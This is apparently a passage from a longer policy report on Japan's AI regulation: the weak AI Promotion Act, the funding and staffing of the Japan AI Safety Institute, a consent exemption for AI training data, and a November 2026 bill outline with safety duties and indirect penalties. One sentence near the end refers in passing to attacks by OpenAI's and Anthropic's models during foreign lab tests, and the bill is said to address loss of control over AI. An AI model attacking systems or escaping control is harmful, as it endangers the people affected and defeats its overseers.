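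Most of the Act sets duties for the government. It created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which is chaired by the prime minister and includes every cabinet minister. It also requires a national AI plan and guidelines in line with international norms. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), effectively only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles addresses companies. It requires them to cooperate with the government's measures.

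Article 16 is the Act's main tool for dealing with risk. Under it, the government collects information on how companies develop and use AI, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and responds with guidance, advice or "other necessary measures". The state can go no further under the present law, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) explains.

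Suppose an app turns photographs of schoolchildren into sexual images. Officials can ask the company how the app works and advise it to block such requests. The company has a legal duty to cooperate, but if it ignores them, officials cannot use the Act to order it to comply or to fine it. They would have to rely on another law, such as the criminal code. Legislators deliberately designed the Act to supplement existing criminal law and industry-specific rules.

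Guidelines cover much of what the Act leaves out. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted general guidelines in December 2025, and two ministries maintain more detailed ones for businesses, last updated in March 2026. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to treat the lack of penalties as a reason to do nothing. That is sensible advice for a company with a reputation to protect in Japan, but an anonymous app developer abroad has less reason to follow it.

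### More than there was in 2024

The Act is weak, but it added legal duties and removed no existing protection. In 2024 companies could ignore the government's guidelines without breaking any AI law. Since 2025 a company that refuses to cooperate breaches a duty, even if it faces no consequences. The Act also requires later governments to keep a national plan and to review the law as circumstances change. The review clause is the legal basis for the bill outlined in November 2026.

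The government was already preparing legislation on the baseline date. A group of experts had been meeting since July 2024, and the Cabinet Office opened their draft report for public comment on 27 December, receiving 4,557 comments. According to an official summary, the final version recommended a mix of law and guidelines, with government investigations and advice. The Act that followed looks much like this recommendation, so the growth speeches of early 2025 probably did little to change it.

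In a February 2024 draft on legal governance, lawyers and an academic working with the governing Liberal Democratic Party asked whether frontier models needed binding regulation (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). In May, a government strategy team discussed when binding law should apply to developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. Japan broke no commitment when it left out these stricter options, because the government had only studied them, whereas Britain's governing party had promised a bill. A critic could still say that Japan chose the mildest of the options it had studied.

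The Act's weakness showed in practice little more than a year after the duty to cooperate became law. In November 2026 a government working group reported that some companies had refused to cooperate with an inquiry under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞. It did not name the companies or the inquiry.

### From ¥380 million to ¥8.8 billion

J-AISI received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times as much, in the one for fiscal 2025. The Diet approves supplementary budgets during the year, on top of the ordinary budget.

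The institute's funding did rise, but nothing guarantees a similar sum the following year, so the increase is weak evidence of what the institute will be able to do in five years. If the ¥8.8 billion had to last three years, the institute would have about ¥2.9 billion a year, which is eight times the earlier sum instead of 23 times.

Some of the money also goes to other bodies. The Cabinet Office of Japan listed four uses in April 2026:

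- Methods for checking whether a model's answers in Japanese are safe, which the institute will also give to companies.
- Safety guidelines for AI agents and a tool for checking them.
- Research on the safety of robots that work beside people, which the institute commissions from AIST, a national research centre for industrial technology.
- Preparatory studies for testing frontier models, agents and robots before release, including work towards a dedicated test facility.

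These are mostly fixed-term projects, but a team of evaluators needs salaries every year, and a scientist with a secure job elsewhere is unlikely to move for money that may run out. In the same paper, the Cabinet Office said the government had to consider that spring how to give the institute stable funding from several ministries. It also wanted to share formal responsibility for the institute with the ministries already in charge, which would require a change in the law.

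At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's paper, ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million, or two-thirds of what Britain's AI Security Institute received for 2025/26 alone. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in December 2025 that her government's latest economic package contained more than ¥400 billion for AI measures, and the institute's sum equals about 2 per cent of that. As in South Korea, a low share does not by itself prove neglect, but it shows that the institute's funding is still small relative to AI spending, despite the 23-fold increase.

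### A target of 200 and a staff of about 30

On 19 December 2025, Takaichi told two ministers to expand the institute towards 200 people, the size of its British counterpart. The same day, the Liberal Democratic Party's digital policy committee asked for 60. The Cabinet Office drafted a roadmap four months later that planned for 60 first.

| Date | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2026 | About 30 (31 in the Cabinet Office's count) | Actual, including part-time staff and people with posts elsewhere |
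| Fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | 60 | Draft roadmap |
| Fiscal 2028 (to March 2029) | 100 | Draft roadmap |
| No date | 200 | Prime minister's target |

Even if the institute keeps to the roadmap, it will have half the promised staff more than three years after the promise. The British institute, which the Cabinet Office says is aiming for 300 staff, may have grown further by then.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives the latest available headcount, about 30 at the end of March. Most of the planned recruitment was due after that date, so it is unclear how close the institute has since come to 60.

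The recruitment plan suggests that expanding the institute will be difficult. The Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 officials between April and July 2026, which would bring the institute's staff to about 44. Five of the 13 were to work on data quality, certification and guidelines for fields such as health care and finance. Three others were to work on administration and three on security. The institute has to hire researchers itself to fill the remaining places, and the loaned officials will stay for only one or two years.

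In its report, the institute blamed a shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay. The governing party had proposed letting it pay more than other public bodies. The institute also described itself as a "virtual organization", whose many partner bodies have different rules for handling information. Evaluators working under several sets of rules may struggle to keep an unreleased model secret, and a developer would want to be sure they could before sharing one.

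### What the institute has built and tested

In its April 2026 paper, the Cabinet Office conceded that J-AISI could neither build its own evaluation tools nor carry out evaluations, and that the institute published tools and data made by others. NEC, a Japanese electronics company, was among the contractors for a program that automatically checks whether an AI gives harmful answers, and the National Institute of Informatics produced data for making models safer in Japanese. J-AISI had not examined models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to manipulate people's opinions.

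J-AISI's report, published a week earlier, is more favourable. In September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool, with code and test data that companies can adapt to their own products. It set up a group of about ten companies to improve the tool. It also took part in joint tests by the international network of safety institutes and published guides on responding to AI incidents and on appointing a chief AI officer.

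Both accounts can be correct. The evaluation tool is probably the one the Cabinet Office credits to contractors, and the joint tests pool the work of several countries. Neither shows that J-AISI could determine by itself whether a new frontier model helps people build a biological weapon. A hospital that wants to check a chatbot for harmful answers may find the Japanese tool more useful than a secret evaluation of an American model, but the tool does little to reveal dangerous capabilities.

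The institute's agreement with Anthropic has similar limits. Under a memorandum of October 2025, the two exchange information about evaluation, develop tests together and discuss trends in the technology. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models. The governing party wanted more, proposing that developers around the world ask J-AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release, with other Japanese bodies helping until J-AISI could do the work alone.

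The draft roadmap starts with building a test environment and moves on to evaluations, including tests of whether a model helps to make chemical or biological weapons. By November 2026 the government's working group was describing J-AISI as carrying out safety evaluations of models, which would be progress since April. It is unclear which models the institute has evaluated, how thoroughly, and whether it received any before their release.

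The Cabinet Office also redefined the institute's purpose in its April paper. J-AISI is to have the knowledge and technology needed for trustworthy AI and so make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, which is the government's growth slogan. The Cabinet Office gave it three tasks: helping good AI products spread, making Japanese industry more competitive through international standards, and preventing AI from endangering lives or national security. An institute with 30 people could easily spend most of its time on the first two because demand for them is greater.

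### Two national plans

The cabinet promised to strengthen the institute in both of its national AI plans, adopted in December 2025 and July 2026. In the first, it called for about doubling the staff immediately. In the second, it promised to recruit more technical specialists but gave no number.

The second plan is more specific about the institute's work. J-AISI is to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, test their hacking abilities and collect reports of incidents from abroad. Evaluations protect people only if ministries act on them, and the government also promised to create a procedure for passing the institute's findings to the ministries that write rules and guidelines.

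In the same plan, the cabinet promised to use Article 16 inquiries more quickly and flexibly, and to have important government computer systems checked for weaknesses using frontier AI. Its promise to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act was hard to test, but a working group started the review within four months.

### Personal data without consent

By July 2026 the Diet had also amended the data protection law. An organisation normally needs people's consent before it gives their personal data to someone else. The amendment removes this requirement if the recipient uses the data only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics, and introduces penalties for breaking the conditions of the exemption.

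For example, a clinic could give patient records, without asking each patient, to a company that trains a model to recognise disease patterns. The exemption would not cover the company's use of the same records to advertise to those patients. As of July, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, had yet to write the detailed rules, which will determine much of what the exemption means for such a clinic.

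This is the clearest loss against the baseline of all Japan's changes. The consent requirement was law at the end of 2024, and Japan has since removed part of it to help AI development. The new penalties may deter misuse, but a patient who objects to any use of her records for training no longer has the same chance to refuse. The change has little to do with the dangers of frontier models, which depend more on what a model can do than on whether patients consented.

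### The outline of November 2026

After years of preferring guidelines, Japan's government moved quickly. The working group on the AI Promotion Act first met on 28 October 2026. Its secretariat presented a first draft of the changes on 11 November, the group received a fuller outline on 18 November, and it discussed the outline of a bill on 27 November.

The group kept that preference. In the outline of 18 November, it rejected regulating the development and use of AI as such and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI. It also rejected a single law for every kind of AI risk. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with most problems. New duties would apply only to very capable AI that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly, or that criminals could use for cyber attacks or for terrorism involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material,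 or explosives.

According to 日本時事新聞, the outline lists five subjects for the law:

1. A duty for providers to take measures that keep their AI safe.
2. A duty to report serious harm, and a power for the government to demand reports.
3. A power for the government to recommend safety measures and then to order them.
4. Penalties for breaching the reporting duties or an order.
5. A larger role for J-AISI.

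The law would cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. A company that merely builds another provider's AI into its product would generally not have the same duties, because the original provider is better placed to make the AI safe. The group also wants to exclude specialised services with little potential for harm.

By 27 November the duties were more detailed. Infobae reported that providers would have to block answers that help with cyber attacks or the listed weapons, and tell the government when they discover serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, named loss of control over AI as one of the threats behind the bill, according to a summary by IT之家. Japan's planned law would therefore use legal duties to address the main dangers that Britain's institute studies.

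### How the penalties would work

The working group wants only what it calls "indirect" penalties. A company would not pay a fine simply because its safety measures were poor.

If a chatbot with many Japanese users gave working instructions for breaking into hospital networks, its provider would be in breach of the new safety duty. The government would first recommend a correction. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a good reason, the government could order it to act, and the provider would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. Separately, the government could demand information about the chatbot, and a provider that refused could be punished.

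This would close the gap that the Article 16 inquiry exposed, because a company could no longer refuse to answer without consequences. Companies would also not be fined for misjudging a new and vague standard, and the government intends to put the technical details in guidelines that it can revise as models change. However, a provider could neglect safety until officials noticed. A warning followed by an order may be enough for a persistent fault, such as a filter that anyone can evade, but it would come too late for an accident that does all its damage in one night. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer for the breach itself.

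It is less clear what would happen to a provider that hides an incident the government does not know about. The list of 18 November includes penalties for breaching the reporting duties, which could cover such a case. But the group's explanation of indirect penalties and Infobae's account of the later text both mention only companies that fail to respond to the government. The question matters because outsiders seldom learn of incidents that a developer conceals.

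The duties would apply to providers of services in Japan, so they might not cover an accident during a test in a foreign laboratory. The EU faces a similar question about the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Official text and press reports

Newspapers reported several figures and powers that are more definite than anything the government has published. Infobae distinguishes the press reports from what the government has published, although it relies on the website Startup Fortune for much of the official text.

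| Point | Government outlines | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | No figure; other Japanese digital laws are to serve as a guide | ¥100 million, about $627,000 (Nikkei) |
| Inspections of company premises | The government will consider whether it needs this power and how to limit it | Possible for companies with weak safeguards (Nikkei) |
| Identity checks on users | Not among the five subjects of 18 November | Required for AI with strong hacking abilities (Seoul Economic Daily) |
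| Companies covered | No names | OpenAI and Anthropic (Jiji Press); also Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek (Seoul Economic Daily) |

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) also reports a prison term of up to a year for individuals. The other reports do not mention this, and the outline of 18 November left the type of penalty open, so the prison term is best treated as unconfirmed.

If Nikkei's figure of ¥100 million is right, the maximum fine would be far above South Korea's 30 million won but far below the EU's, which is at least €15 million. A frontier developer could easily pay the Japanese fine, and might care more about a public order from the Japanese government, which its corporate customers would read.

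The government has also not decided which models the law will cover. It may use the amount of computation in training as one measure, and its working group compared the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with the 10^26 in American state laws. But the outlines don't set a computation threshold or a minimum number of Japanese users for a service to be covered. The government is looking at American deadlines for reporting incidents, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The law would be much stricter with a low threshold and a 72-hour deadline than with a high threshold and a 15-day deadline.

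### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November, and their views differed. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also asked countries to accept one another's evaluations so that developers would not have to repeat tests for each government.

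Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any requirement that companies must meet before releasing a model. It wanted incident reports only for cases that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. The Japanese developer SB Intuitions worried that rules that did not cover foreign services would put domestic companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's submission is not public.

The 18 November outline has something for each of them: it aims for consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets and coverage of foreign services. The government went further than Google wanted on incidents, because providers would also have to report a concrete risk of serious harm. The published accounts describe no requirement to submit a model to J-AISI before release, which is the duty that would constrain frontier developers most.

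### Looser and stricter rules in the same week

On 24 November, three days before the working group discussed penalties, another government panel began reviewing existing rules to widen the use of AI. It is considering whether AI could do some of the work that the law now reserves for lawyers and tax advisers, according to Tin Tức's *Nhật Bản xây dựng nguyên tắc cải cách AI và kỹ thuật số*. Under the panel's draft principles, new technology may generally be used once it meets safety and other requirements, while people remain responsible for what it does. The panel expects to discuss liability for AI's mistakes until about June 2027.

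Akihisa Shiozaki, a deputy minister with posts in both the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency, spoke at both meetings. Wanting AI to draft tax returns is compatible with wanting developers to stop it from helping with cyber attacks. Japan is pursuing both aims, with looser rules for everyday uses and a plan for stricter ones for frontier AI, so its policy does not fit the story of a turn from safety to growth.

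The plan may still change. Infobae reports that the government intends to hold a public consultation and submit the bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) says only that the government wants to finish the bill early. Until the Diet passes it, companies have the same duties as in 2025, and a provider that ignores an Article 16 inquiry still faces no penalty under the AI Promotion Act.

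J-AISI may carry out the technical investigations under the new law. If so, it would have to examine models whose developers might prefer to keep their methods secret, and advise officials on whether to issue an order. The institute would need its own permanent, salaried evaluators for this work well before it reaches 200 staff.
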